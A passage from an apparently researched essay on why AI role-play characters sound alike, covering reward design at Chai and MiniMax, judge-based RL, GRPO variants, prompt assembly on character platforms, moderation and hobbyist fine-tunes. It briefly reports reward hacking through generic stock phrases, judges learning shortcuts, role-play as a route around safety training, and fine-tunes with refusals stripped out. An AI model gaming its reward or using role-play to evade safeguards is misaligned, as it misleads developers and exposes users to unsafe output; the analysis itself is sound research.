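Rewarding replies that kept the conversation going produced the longest conversations, but rewarding replies that users didn't regenerate increased the number of returning users by twice as much. A platform that measured only conversation length would have chosen the wrong reward, even for its own commercial goals. Star ratings were less useful. About 84% were the maximum four stars, and a reward model trained to predict four-star replies made no clear difference to conversation length.

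None of these measures tests whether Chai's characters differed from one another. The reward model also had little information for judging whether a reply suited its character, since it read only the last few exchanges or the last 256 tokens of the conversation. It could learn what keeps people talking in general, and that kind of reward makes different characters, such as the sailor and the nurse, sound alike. CHAI's *Applied Research*, an undated company page, lists RLHF and DPO alongside best-of-N selection and still presents engagement and monetisation as the measures that better models improve.

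### How MiniMax trains M2-her

MiniMax describes a more elaborate approach in *A Deep Dive into the MiniMax-M2-her* (2026), written after three years of running Talkie and Xingye. The company treats loss of range as a central risk. Niche characters on its platforms have small, loyal audiences drawn by the characters' quirks, and MiniMax fears that if a model "merely learns the 'average,' characters will homogenize". Dierking and colleagues' RLHF runs give this worry some support, since disagreement among raters did little to preserve the minority view.

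Training has two phases. The first generates synthetic dialogue in a loop:

1. The pipeline draws characters and users at random from a library of prompts. MiniMax puts its internal library at more than a million.
2. Expert models, fine-tuned on different styles of writing, play the character and the user. A planning module guides the plot and the emotional tone.
3. Best-of-N sampling filters out weak replies.
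4. A judge model periodically reviews the dialogue and rewrites passages that have gone wrong.
5. The rewritten passage becomes the starting point for the next round.

Several steps are meant to add variety. The sampling counteracts over-represented story types, and the pipeline fills out thin character prompts with a setting and plot. It also lets a speaker take several turns in a row, so conversations don't all have the same rhythm.

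The pool of expert models is a sensible way to address the problem with datasets like OpenCharacter's, where one teacher model's habits appear in every character. But the later steps could remove some of the variety the pool adds. If a single judge rewrites passages from every expert, its stylistic preferences affect all of them, and each rewritten passage then shapes the dialogue that follows. MiniMax doesn't report how varied the dialogue is before and after this editing.

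In the second phase, MiniMax deploys the model, collects signals from users, trains on them with RLHF, and redeploys. The signals include regenerations and the time people spend in a session. MiniMax interprets them more cautiously than Chai did in 2023, when Irvine and colleagues assumed that a user who regenerates a reply is dissatisfied with it. MiniMax found that regenerations cluster at turning points in the story, such as a confession of love, where users try several versions looking for a perfect moment. A reward built from these signals may therefore draw heavily on sentimental scenes and provide less information about how a character should behave in everyday scenes, such as buying bread.

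Before training, the company cleans the signals. It removes systematic biases by sorting the people who supply the signals into groups, gives more weight to session duration than to the number of turns, and discards signals below a minimum quality. This weighting fits Chai's finding that the number of messages in a conversation is a poor guide to whether users return.

MiniMax considers loss of entropy the main danger in this phase and stops training early when diversity drops. It adds that RLHF tends to overfit quickly, often by the second epoch. Stopping early leaves the model somewhere between *p₀* and *p\**, much as a smaller *β* would. But this protection may not last over repeated rounds. If each round starts from the previous round's model and the reward stays the same, the factors multiply, so four rounds at *β* = 5 have the same optimum as one round at *β* = 20. A 73/27 split in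 the first round would reach 98/2 by the fourth. Fresh synthetic data or a restart from an earlier model would prevent this, but the company's account isn't detailed enough to show whether it uses either.

In the older A/B tests, when MiniMax replaced the underlying model, even with a better one, long-term users often felt that the change in style violated the character's established voice. This suggests that some of what they took for the character came from the model.

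### HER and a judge that adapts to the scene

MiniMax also took part in a more open project with Fudan University. In *HER*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on dialogue from CoSER's novels, then applied reinforcement learning with rewards from a judge model. They started from a base checkpoint, which brings the project closer than CoSER or OpenCharacter to teaching a base model from human-written dialogue. But a commercial model added thoughts to every turn and revised the actions and speech to match, so the characters no longer speak entirely in the novelists' words.

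HER separates the model's thinking as a performer from the character's own thoughts. Before each reply, the model writes a hidden plan. When Elizabeth Bennet meets Darcy at Pemberley, for instance, the plan is for her to stay polite and deflect with irony. The visible reply then contains Elizabeth's thoughts, gestures and speech. The judge never sees the plan, so a well-argued analysis of Elizabeth increases the reward only if it improves her visible behaviour.

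A teacher model wrote the plans used as training data. It drafted each plan from the conversation so far, then rewrote it given what the character did next and removed any of the character's first-person thoughts.

To compare two replies, the judge writes a few principles for the particular scene, weighs both replies against each one, and gives a verdict. Du and colleagues tested this design on 4,739 pairs that human experts had labelled. A judge with a fixed set of principles matched the experts' labels on 60% of pairs. With principles written for each case, the match rose to 86%, and it reached 93% when the judge compared the replies side by side and wrote out its reasoning. The first gain matters most for persona range because it suggests that people's preferences depend heavily on the character and the scene, and a judge that captures this would reward curtness in the sailor.

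The 93% figure is probably too high. On a separate set, two human experts agreed with each other only 84% of the time, and the trained judge was right on 74% of the study's 800 test pairs. Its training labels came from a teacher model, which disagreed with the experts mainly over subtle emotion and style, the areas where characters most need to differ. The paper is also inconsistent about the source of its preferences. An appendix covers behavioural signals from a live product, but the ethics statement denies any use of user-derived signals.

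Judges can also learn shortcuts. When Du and colleagues trained one on unbalanced examples, it came to favour the same reply on every principle. The share of comparisons in which each reply won on at least one principle fell from 18% to 6%. They then rebalanced the data by varying which reply came first and including cases where the reply that won on most principles still lost overall. With the rebalanced data, the share held steady at around 70%, and the judge's accuracy was four points higher.

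In the final stage, the model receives a reward of +1 when the judge prefers its reply to one from the frozen SFT model, −1 when the judge prefers the other, and 0 for a tie. Du and colleagues switched off the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so only the limits on the size and number of updates keep the model from concentrating on the kinds of reply the judge most often prefers.

### One layout for every character

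HER also clearly demonstrates collapse. Replies can arrange thoughts, actions and speech in many orders, but in the first version of the synthetic data, 75% of turns used a thought, then an action, then speech. Du and colleagues had a model rearrange the turns, splitting a long thought in two or moving a gesture to the end, until the most common layout accounted for about 22%.

The researchers then followed two training runs, sampling 512 replies at every step. In one run, a single layout accounted for more than 90% of replies by step 28. In the other run, which used diversified data, the most common layout's share stayed between 43% and 54% for all 100 steps.

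| | Collapsed run | Diversified run |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with the commonest layout | 96.1% | 49.2% |
| Number of different layouts | 4 | 21 |
| Entropy of layouts, in bits | 0.28 | 2.15 |
| Distinct-2 (variety of word pairs) | 0.433 | 0.426 |
| Self-BLEU, four-word phrases (overlap between replies) | 0.0140 | 0.0013 |

The change is in the direction the reward formula predicts. If the collapsed run learned from the original data, matching that data would have taken the layout to only about 75%, so something else must have pushed it to 96%. Without a penalty, even a slight advantage in the judge's scores is enough to do this, and training has far more opportunities to reinforce a layout that already appears in most samples.

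Word-level variety barely reflected this collapse. The collapsed run scored slightly higher on distinct-2, the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number. A reply in which a widow thinks of her husband, lifts a teacup and asks about the weather has the same structure as one in which a pirate thinks of gold, draws a knife and demands a map. The two replies may share no phrases, because the cards and scenes supply different words, so counting word pairs reveals almost nothing about the order of the parts.

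Self-BLEU, which measures how much each reply overlaps with the others, was about eleven times higher for four-word phrases in the collapsed run. Those replies therefore shared more stock wording as well as a common structure, though the overlap was small in absolute terms. Someone who checked only the usual count of distinct phrases would have missed the collapse.

Diversified data prevented the model from settling on one layout, but varied layouts don't necessarily make for varied characters. The entropy figure pools all the replies, so it would be equally high whether the widow and the pirate both used the same 21 layouts at random or each had a characteristic way of mixing thought and speech. Layout would contribute to persona range only in the second case.

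### Generic phrases that win reward

Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its score without getting better at the task. In role-play, it can do this with stock phrases that suit almost any character. In *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly saw models produce generic gestures, thoughts and lines during training even as their rewards rose.

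They blame the way the usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), assigns credit. The model writes several replies to the same prompt. Each reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the reply receives that advantage. If a reply earns a high reward because of one line that only this character would say, the stock phrases around it, such as a sigh or a meaningful glance, get equal credit. Those phrases can recur on thousands of character cards, while the distinctive line may never come up again.

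Their benchmark results are consistent with this. After they added structured reasoning and GRPO to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its average on CoSER's test rose from 41.3 to 45.8, but its score for fidelity to the character fell from 37.4 to 34.5. A smaller Qwen model showed the same pattern more weakly. A Llama model improved on both measures, so the loss is not inevitable. They also added the reasoning and the reinforcement learning together, so it is hard to say how much of the drop the reward caused.

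Xu and colleagues propose a remedy called role-aware policy optimisation (RAPO). For each token, they compute the model's uncertainty about what comes next with the card and without it:

$$s_t = H(\text{next token without the card}) - H(\text{next token with the card})$$

A value far from zero, whether positive or negative, means the card influences the token. RAPO gives such tokens up to 20% more credit in a successful reply and up to 10% less blame in an unsuccessful one. The lighter blame seems to matter most for keeping output varied. The model's entropy rose from about 1.3 to 2.0 and stabilised with it, but declined as it had under GRPO when the researchers removed it.

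RAPO raised the Qwen model's fidelity score to 37.5, recovering what GRPO had lost but leaving the score almost exactly where it had been before any training. Giving extra credit to tokens that depend on the character card could also encourage a model to recite the card. In the paper's example, a scientist named Selene Orrick enters a cavern, and within one short reply the trained model mentions her amber eyes, the scar on her nose and her earlier fieldwork. This resembles the overloaded utterances of Kang and colleagues' simulated users.

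### Adjusting rewards for each character

Another difficulty is that some characters earn high scores more easily than others. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Character-R1*, therefore keep a separate running mean *μ* and variance *σ²* for each character and each type of reward, and use them to rescale the raw reward *r*:

$$\text{adjusted reward} = \frac{r - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}$$

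The small constant *ε* prevents division by zero. Since many characters appear too rarely for reliable averages, the researchers cluster similar descriptions and share the statistics within each cluster. A quiet character whose best replies score only 0.4 can now influence training as much as a charming one whose replies routinely score 0.8.

This makes the competition between characters fairer, but it does not change which of a character's replies score higher. For a single type of reward, subtracting a mean and dividing by a positive number does not change the order of two replies. If a judge scores the sailor's warm reply above his curt one, the warm reply still scores higher after normalisation, and the gap may grow if the sailor's scores had varied little.

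In *CRPO*, a later method from the same research group, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that GRPO can reward out-of-character replies because it compares replies within a group. If every reply in a group has lost the character's style, the most sensible one still scores above the group's average and gets reinforced. CRPO therefore splits the reward in two. It compares how well a reply handles the situation with the rest of its group, and compares its style with the character's own past average.

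CRPO also adds to each group one reply that the model wrote without seeing the character card. This generic reply should score poorly on style, which raises the relative standing of replies with a distinctive voice. The comparison directly pushes the model away from its default voice, but it doesn't ensure that different characters sound different from each other. If a sailor and a nurse both took on the theatrical manner described in *The Assistant Axis*, their replies would differ from the generic one but still sound alike.

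## How character platforms run many characters on one model

Training fixes a role-play model's weights, and a platform then has to produce all its characters from them. *Prompt Guiding Explained*, Chaiverse's guide for outside developers who submit models to Chai, reports about 5 million user-made characters on the app. Separate weights for each would be impractical. The nine single-character models in Yu and colleagues' experiment each needed 12 GB of memory, so 5 million would need 60 million GB.

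Platforms instead store each character as text and put that text in the prompt when a user starts talking. If *d* is the character card, *b* any background notes, and *c* the conversation so far, each reply *u* comes from

$$p_\theta(u \mid d, b, c)$$

Every character runs on the same weights *θ*, so two characters can differ only through their prompts, and only as much as those weights make the reply depend on the prompt.

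### From character card to reply

SillyTavern's *Character Design*, part of the role-play interface's documentation, uses the example of Aqua, a goddess of water who likes drinking and doing nothing. The table shows what goes into a character prompt and what happens to each part once the conversation outgrows the context window, the most text the model can process at once.

| Part of the prompt | Aqua's version | When space runs out |
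|---|---|---|
| Name, description, personality, scenario | A cheerful goddess who likes to get drunk | Always stays |
| Sample dialogue | Aqua giggles and asks for a drink in return for advice | Drops out block by block |
| First message | A long greeting with gestures | Disappears with the old messages |
| Lorebook entries | Notes on people and places in Aqua's world | Come and go with their keywords |
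| Chat history | Everything said so far | Loses the oldest messages first |

Suppose a user asks Aqua for help preparing for a duel. The order of the parts varies between platforms, but the reply comes about roughly like this:

1. The software fetches the card and puts its permanent fields into the prompt, replacing placeholders with Aqua's name and the user's.
2. It searches the recent messages for keywords from the lorebook, a collection of background notes. NovelAI, a story-writing service, inserts an entry's text whenever the entry's activation key turns up in the recent context. In a sample script from the platform JanitorAI, the word "duel" adds a line about the character's narrowing stance to the personality and one about dust motes to the scenario.
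3. It adds the sample dialogue if there is room, and the chat history up to the user's question.
4. It ends the prompt with Aqua's name and a colon, so that the likeliest continuation is something Aqua would say. Templates for Prompt Poet, Character.AI's own prompt-writing tool, end this way in the documentation on Socket, a site that tracks software packages.
5. The model writes the reply token by token. The platform may filter it, or choose among several candidates as Chai did, and then adds the reply to the history for the next turn.

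Shanahan and colleagues describe much the same method for turning a base model into a chatbot. But a platform's model has usually had further training, so it no longer has a base model's full range when following the script.

All the characters also share the template. In the Prompt Poet examples, the character, whatever its name, is instructed to be helpful and never harmful to humans. These examples are demonstrations with a character who helps with homework, but a line like that in a live template would also apply to pirates and villains.

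Lorebooks mostly add knowledge. Character.AI introduced one in beta in 2026 so that creators could attach world history, locations and backstories to their characters, according to AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment*. SillyTavern's *World Info* warns that an entry guides the model but doesn't guarantee that its content will appear in the reply. Whether it does depends on how well the model uses extra information, so a detailed lorebook can't make up for a model that doesn't use it.

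Space in the context window was once the main constraint. Chai's default window was 512 tokens, and a character's persona could take up at most half of it. SillyTavern's documentation describes a 1,000-token card in a 2,048-token window, which leaves room for about three exchanges. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, a study of 16 platforms by Wei, Zhang and Tyson, notes that most platforms now have fairly large windows.

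Long conversations still fill the context window, and cost affects what a platform removes. Character.AI grew from 300 to more than 30,000 generated replies per second in 18 months, according to ZenML's *Scaling a High-Traffic LLM Chat Application to 30,000 Messages Per Second* (2023). At that scale, it is worth reusing the computation for the part of the prompt that hasn't changed since the last turn. Prompt Poet therefore cuts old messages in large batches, because trimming a little on every turn would keep changing the start of the history, and less could be reused. As a result, the model often loses more of the conversation than the window requires.

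The material that drops out may include the best guide to a character's voice. Storychat, another character platform, tells creators that the model imitates the first message and the sample dialogue most strongly. This is a vendor's advice and not a measurement, but it makes sense for a system that continues text. Once the samples are gone, the only examples of how Aqua talks are the replies the model has written for her. Those replies then serve as samples for the next one, even if they have drifted toward the model's usual manner.

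The ChinaTalk article describes something similar. Its writer set up an 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop to speak as the writer, based on a year of diary entries. The replies began in the diary's confessional tone and gradually turned into what the article calls the "DeepSeek voice", didactic and vacuous. This is one person's experience with a small model, and larger models may stay in character longer.

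There is better evidence that cards affect behaviour on live platforms. Wei and colleagues put 5,000 questions designed to draw unsafe answers to the 100 most popular characters on each platform, 50 questions per character, and repeated the test with 100 random characters. The rate of unsafe answers varied between characters in the same app and correlated with their age, occupation, personality and relationship to the user. With only 50 questions each, a character's rate would typically vary by about seven percentage points by chance, but chance variation wouldn't correlate with the traits on the cards. The character a shared model plays evidently affects its behaviour, at least in what it will say.

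### Character.AI's changes of model

Character.AI has replaced the model behind its characters several times. It opened its public beta in 2022 with models it had pretrained itself. In an interview with the investment firm a16z, co-founder Noam Shazeer said the company didn't want to fine-tune for a particular domain or use, because people want to talk about everything. On that view, a general model provides the range of characters, and the user selects from it with a prompt.

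In August 2024, Google licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, according to The Decoder. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Character.AI said that many more pretrained models had become available since it started, so it would use other companies' models more, alongside its own, and put more effort into post-training. A company that builds on another company's model may inherit an assistant's habits, depending on which checkpoint it starts from. It can avoid this by pretraining its own model and never making it an assistant.

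Character.AI gave users a choice of "chat styles" in February 2025. *Character.AI Introduces Customizable Chat Styles for Enhanced User Experience* (Lang, 2025) lists the first three. Meow was quick, witty and open only to adults. Roar balanced speed and intelligence and was open to everyone. Nyan gave more thoughtful replies and was available to paying subscribers.

By August 2025, Character.AI was post-training open-weight models with methods that included SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. *Character.AI Enhances Engagement with New Open-Source Models* (Pinkston, 2025) reports that in the company's tests, users spent 22% more time on the platform and had 13% more sessions, and retention among light users rose by 14%. The company then released one of the new models, PipSqueak, to millions of people. Like Chai's measures in 2023, these figures show that people used the app more, but not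 whether its characters had become more or less alike.

Character.AI continued to write about its in-house models on its blog. *Character.AI's Kaiju* (Ellis, 2025) describes a family of three sizes, the smallest with 13 billion parameters. A month later, *Character.ai Unveils Efficient Techniques for Large-Scale Pretraining* (Kim, 2025) reported that the company had shifted its focus to open-source foundations. Kaiju is a dense model, in which every parameter works on every token, but the chip maker AMD describes helping Character.AI to serve mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time. So Kaiju was not the only model behind the characters, and the company was probably moving away from it.

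Character.AI reduced its choice of chat styles in spring 2026. On 28 April, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), it announced PipSqueak 2 as the new default for free accounts and immediately retired Roar, Pawly and some other styles. It moved Meow, Soft Launch and others to a legacy menu that it planned to close around 8 May, and switched existing chats to the latest style. RoboRhythms (2026), a blog, reports that after the cutoff free users could choose only PipSqueak 2 or DeepSqueak, with limits on DeepSqueak, and that Soft Launch returned for subscribers. PiunikaWeb also reported that many users disliked the new style, and that by mid-May the company was offering PipSqueak 2 Yap, a temporary model with more dialogue.

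Moving existing chats to new weights comes close to a natural experiment, since the characters' cards presumably stayed the same. But 404 Media's *'Lobotomized'* also mentions new filters and content restrictions, tighter usage limits and age verification in the same period. If a character suddenly seems generic, its user can't easily tell whether the weights or a filter caused it.

The platform has had this problem since at least 2024, when 404 Media described a user who believed that her bots had changed after some of the best weeks she had seen. A new model could have caused the change, but so could a stricter filter, a different template, lost history or chance in sampling. The company's announcement confirms that it replaced the models in April 2026, but users infer only from their own chats that the replacement made its characters more alike.

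### Loyal audiences on Talkie and Xingye

MiniMax has a strong commercial reason to care about unusual characters. Talkie and Xingye are its largest source of revenue, according to ChinaTalk. MiniMax reports that niche characters have loyal audiences, which keeps popularity from following the usual power law, where a few items get most of the attention.

Voice seems to be at least part of the attraction, since long-term users noticed when a new model changed how their characters talked. But a user may be as attached to a character's backstory or picture as to its voice, and the company doesn't publish retention figures for these characters.

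Users also want different things from the same character. Some enjoy a slow romance, others want the plot to move quickly, and they rarely tell the model which they prefer. The number of turns falls significantly after turn 20, which MiniMax takes as a sign that novelty sustains the early part of a conversation and emotional connection has to sustain the rest. A stock manner that charms people at first could therefore do well in short tests but fail to keep users interested in longer conversations.

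An older approach was to build one companion for everybody. Microsoft designed XiaoIce, released in China in 2014, to keep people talking for as long as possible, and by 2018 its users averaged 23 exchanges per session. Wu Wei, who led applied science on XiaoIce from 2018 to 2020, told ChinaTalk that developers can now build hundreds of thousands of characters, and that one of them will inevitably suit any given person. This follows only if the characters differ, because a hundred thousand character cards that all produce much the same voice would offer little more choice than XiaoIce did.

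### Menus and mixtures of models

A platform can get around the limits of a single set of weights by using several models. It can let users choose among them, as Character.AI did, or mix them itself, as Chai did in 2024 by alternating several models within one conversation. The two approaches affect persona range quite differently.

Suppose that a platform picks model *k* with probability *w_k* on each turn, regardless of the character. For a given card and conversation, the entropy of the replies (how unpredictable they are) is then

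$$H(U) = \sum_k w_k H_k(U) + I(U; K)$$

Here *H_k* is the entropy under model *k* alone, and *I(U; K)* is how much a reply reveals about which model wrote it. Because *I(U; K)* is never negative, mixing gives a character at least as much variety as the separate models do on average, and more if their voices are recognisably different.

It does not make different characters less alike. Let *T* be the total variation distance between two characters, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of replies. For two cards *d* and *d′* at the same point in a conversation, the triangle inequality gives

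$$T_{\text{mix}}(d, d') \le \sum_k w_k T_k(d, d')$$

Random mixing can't separate two characters further than the individual models separate them on average. Take the nurse and the sailor again, with invented numbers for the share of warm replies under two models:

| | Nurse | Sailor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Model B | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| A or B at random on each turn | 75% | 45% | 30 points |
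| Nurse on A, sailor on B | 90% | 20% | 70 points |

The random mixture makes the sailor less predictable but no more sailor-like than model B alone does. Matching each character to a suitable model makes the characters differ much more than either model could alone. A bad match, with the nurse on B and the sailor on A, would make the sailor the warmer of the two.

A menu of models can therefore widen a platform's range if users choose well and the models really differ. Storychat tells users that each of its models has a distinct personality, which is a reason to offer a menu but also implies that much of a character's personality comes from the model. Character.AI's first menu was limited in another way, because the styles available to users depended on their age and whether they paid. A teenager without a subscription could use only Roar, whatever the character.

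The models a platform lets users choose from may also come to sound alike if it trains them all on feedback from the same users, with the same measure of success. Alternating between models within a conversation carries a similar risk. Each model continues a history that the others partly wrote, so it may pick up their phrasing and give the character a blend of voices instead of the one its card describes.

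Character.AI also listed "ensemble inference" among its techniques in 2025. The term generally means combining several models to produce one output. Its effect on persona range depends on how the system chooses among the models. Choosing based on the character card could match models to characters, while always choosing the most engaging reply would favour the same manner for every character.

### Moderation and law

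Platforms keep some of the voices a model can produce from reaching users by filtering replies, hiding characters or excluding people. Wei and colleagues found these controls fairly weak. Characters on the 16 platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the test questions, compared with 17.7% for a set of general-purpose models. The researchers point out that many platforms fine-tune their models for less restricted dialogue, and that role-play is a known way around a model's safety training. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of role-play.

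A platform can have a high rate of unsafe answers without having a wide range of characters. If the librarian and the gangster both explain how to commit fraud, the platform has lost a distinction between them. Wei and colleagues don't want to remove all unsafe content, since a world of inoffensive characters would lack depth. A filter that checks each reply without considering the story can't easily distinguish a convincing villain from a harmful answer.

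Character.AI changed its filter, which users call "Bob", in August 2025 after months of complaints that it was too aggressive (TechIssuesToday, 2025). Soon after a lawsuit blamed the platform for a teenager's suicide, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) noted that the company would stop letting under-18s chat freely with its characters by the end of November 2025. Doctors are ordinary roles in fiction, but Pennsylvania later sued because characters on the site had claimed to be licensed medical professionals.

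China regulates the relationship between user and character more directly. Its rules on human-like interactive AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, and ChinaTalk describes them as the first of their kind in any country. They bar providers from manipulating users into emotional dependence and from offering minors close virtual relationships, such as relatives or partners. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use the services. ByteDance and Alibaba responded by withdrawing some of their companion products.

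The rules appear to allow fictional role-play, but ChinaTalk found it unclear how the regulator would define a virtual close relationship when enforcing them. A story in which a 16-year-old's character marries a prince might or might not count as one. The ban on fostering dependence might also apply to training, since MiniMax uses session length as a sign of satisfaction.

Chinese role-players complain that the moderation rules on their apps keep changing. Teenagers tend to use the large companies' apps, while websites such as Rubii and Mufy moderate less and attract more adults. When a platform becomes too strict, some users move to another site, and others run a model on their own computers, where they can choose the model weights as well as the character card.

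## Community fine-tunes and merges of open-weight models

Role-players who run a model at home can choose its weights, and some make their own. They usually take a company's open-weight model, train it further on stories and role-play, and publish the result on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with a description called a model card.

People make these models for different reasons. Drummer, a software engineer who makes role-play models, argues that today's foundation models are optimised for uncreative work, and also cites learning and fun as reasons. Others want a model that refuses less or lets stories end badly. A downloaded model also can't change overnight the way Character.AI's did in April 2026.

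Home-made models aren't every enthusiast's first choice. The Chinese role-players who spoke to ChinaTalk overwhelmingly preferred American frontier models, which are mostly closed.

### Role-play's share of open-weight use

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), the OpenRouter study that ChinaTalk cited, has the best usage figures. It draws on metadata from more than 100 trillion tokens of the gateway's traffic. Role-play made up about 52% of the tokens on open-weight models, and programming, the next largest use, 15% to 20%. Open-weight models accounted for about a third of all traffic by late 2025, so role-play on them was roughly a sixth of the total.

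Role-players moved toward open models during 2025. Closed models handled about 70% of role-play tokens in May, but 42% by late in the year.

These shares are approximate. The researchers never saw the conversations and relied on a Google text classifier, which OpenRouter ran on the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25% of prompts. The prompts came from users who had agreed to this in return for a discount. The study counts adult content as role-play, though some of it may involve no character. People with private stories may have turned down the discount, which could leave some role-play uncounted.

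The study also reveals little about hobbyists' models. The ten makers with the most open-weight traffic, led by DeepSeek, are all companies, and OpenRouter has no record of what people run on their own computers.

### Chat logs and forum stories

PygmalionAI, a community of role-play enthusiasts, built *Pygmalion 6B* on GPT-J, the base model Chai also used. The community trained it on 56 MB of dialogue, some of it partly machine-generated. The prompt format already resembled those of today's platforms.

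To get more data, the community collected chats from Character.AI. *PIPPA* (Gosling and Dale, 2023) describes a browser script that volunteers used to donate their chats from December 2022 onward. The public part of the dataset contains 25,940 conversations with 1,254 characters, or about 1.05 million messages. The median conversation has 10 turns, but the mean is 40 and the longest has 11,491, so a few devoted users supplied much of the text. Anime, fantasy and action characters are the most common, which reflects who donated.

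In these chats between people and Character.AI's model, the model wrote the characters' lines, so training another model to reproduce those lines is a form of distillation, or training one model on another's output. Character.AI was still pretraining its own models at the time, which made this one an unusual teacher. Gosling and Dale noticed that the model's messages ran longer than people's and suspected that its training data included role-play text. A model trained on its output might avoid the standard assistant's voice but pick up Character.AI's.

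*LIMA ERP data (LimaRP)*, a dataset first published in July 2023, is much closer to human role-play. Its compiler selected about 2,000 conversations between pairs of people on adults-only forums, following the LIMA principle that a small, carefully chosen collection is enough. Different people wrote different characters, so each writer's habits appear only in that writer's characters, as with CoSER's novelists.

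LimaRP's compiler acknowledges several faults in the dataset. Many conversations are polite to the point of dullness, perhaps because forum partners try to respect each other, and the set lacks diversity. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred most of the early character descriptions from the conversations and missed some traits. If a sarcastic character's description never mentions sarcasm, the model can't learn to connect the description with the sarcastic dialogue. The compiler reports that models trained on LimaRP can seem to ignore parts of a description.

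Later projects used more human text. PygmalionAI trained *Pygmalion-3 12B* from the base version of Mistral's Nemo on hundreds of millions of tokens, including PIPPA and role-play forums. The maker of *Ministral 3 14B writer sft rp v3* used 42,366 human role-play sessions and reports that the model handles character cards well, although the data contained none. Like a base model, it depends on its prompt, and the maker says it often fails when the prompt is empty or badly written.

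### Copying Claude's prose

The Magnum series has the most explicit distillation goal of these families, to replicate the prose quality of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus. *magnum v4 123b* starts from Mistral Large Instruct, and the 72-billion-parameter version starts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Its makers trained the 72-billion-parameter version on Claude Opus's responses to instructions, with the refusals removed, and on Claude's creative writing.

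Other model families also train on Claude's output. *EVA LLaMA 3.33 70B v0.0* uses a collection of Opus replies made by Kalomaze, a hobbyist whose data also went into Magnum. Sao10K's *Llama-3.1-70B-Euryale-v2.2* mixes human and Claude text, and its role-play examples build on a set that pairs character cards with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sao10K stresses that the conversational data is completely different from Magnum's, but Claude wrote much of both, so a user who switches from Magnum to Euryale may still notice the same turns of phrase.

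Distillation could widen or narrow a model's range. If Claude plays a pirate and a librarian more distinctly than Qwen does, a Qwen student that copies Claude well will differentiate the two characters better than before, but it will also pick up any habits that Claude gives both. If style transfers as easily as it did in the Ditto experiments, a smaller student may learn Claude's cadence before it learns to work out what a particular character would do.

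Makers of role-play fine-tunes filter their training data to limit assistant habits. They remove refusals, which are one obvious habit, and Sao10K also removed "slop", the hobbyists' word for stock phrases. These filters mostly catch habits that someone has already noticed.

Prompts can also add uniformity. The recommended prompt for the 72B Magnum tells the model to include dialogue, actions and thoughts in every response. The model could not follow this instruction while playing a sailor who barely speaks and never reflects. The prompt also tells the model to use symbols such as "!" and "~" where they fit, and forbids positivity bias and purple prose.

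### Replacing the cheerful default

Drummer tries to change the assistant's outlook more than its prose. He argues that a model limited to a positive view of the world also has a limited imagination, and that fine-tuning can "adjust and broaden the language". His models include Cydonia 24B v4.3 and Artemis 31B, a 2026 fine-tune of Google's Gemma 4. His *Portfolio 2025* lists at least 15 others, from 4 to 123 billion parameters. The model cards for Cydonia and Artemis explain his aims at length but don't name the training data.

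LatitudeGames, the company behind the text-adventure service AI Dungeon, is more open about how it trained *Wayfarer-12B* (2025). It started from the Nemo base model and trained it first on 180,000 instruction examples in chat format, then on equal parts synthetic text adventures and role-play. The company generated the adventures by having one language model narrate published AI Dungeon scenarios while another played them.

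Each scenario had five playthroughs, each with a different type of player and starting character. Neither model could see the other's reasoning, so the player could surprise the narrator. A game ended after 8,000 tokens or when the main character died.

Wayfarer's stories are deliberately pessimistic, to counter the positivity of other models. Pessimism suits a dangerous game, but it is also a one-sided signal like those in Dierking and colleagues' experiments. A narrator who expects every plan to fail has a different default from one who expects success, but not necessarily a wider range. LatitudeGames' *Wayfarer-2-12B* (2025) slowed the pace and raised the stakes further. LatitudeGames' *Wayfarer Large 70B Llama 3.3* (2025) applied the approach to an assistant-tuned model.

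LatitudeGames also made *Hearthfire 24B*, a gentler model for slow scenes of everyday life, which keeps more of its starting model's warmth. Its 2026 model, *Equinox-31B*, was trained on the data from both Hearthfire and Wayfarer 2. The company says Equinox handles dungeons and candlelit conversations equally well, but recommends the older models to players who want either extreme.

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't require the model to settle on a middle tone, because the loss is lowest when the model matches the tone of each scene. A middle tone makes sense only when the prompt doesn't show whether it calls for a dungeon scene or a candlelit one, or when the model hasn't learned to tell the two apart. LatitudeGames doesn't report testing which of these happened.

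| Model | Starting checkpoint | Data | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pygmalion 6B | GPT-J (base) | Real and partly machine-generated dialogue | Proof of concept for dialogue |
| Pygmalion-3 12B | Mistral Nemo (base) | PIPPA, forum role-play, creative writing, instructions | Role-play |
| Magnum v4 123B | Mistral Large Instruct | Claude's writing, judging by the 72B version | The prose quality of Claude 3 |
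| Euryale v2.2 | Llama 3.1 70B, version unstated | Human and Claude text | Role-play and creative writing |
| Artemis 31B | Gemma 4 31B, version unstated | Undisclosed | Creativity, fewer refusals, less forced positivity |
| Wayfarer 12B | Mistral Nemo (base) | Instructions, simulated adventures, role-play | Danger and failure |
| Equinox 31B | Gemma 4 31B Instruct | Data from Wayfarer 2 and Hearthfire | A balance of grim and gentle |

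The models in the table that started from a base checkpoint have 12 billion parameters or fewer. Hobbyists still use small base models, as in *Trouper-v2-12B*, whose maker wants characters that don't sound like AI. But a base model also has to learn to follow instructions, which an assistant model can already do. LimaRP's compiler came to regret including no instruction data, because models trained on LimaRP alone needed merging with smarter ones.

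### What an adapter can change

Many hobbyists can't afford to retrain a large model in full, so they train low-rank adapters like Neeko's. The full update formula includes a fixed scale *s*:

$$W = W_0 + sBA$$

If *W₀* has *m* rows and *n* columns, then *B* has *m* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *n* columns. The number *r*, called the rank, is much smaller than *m* or *n*.

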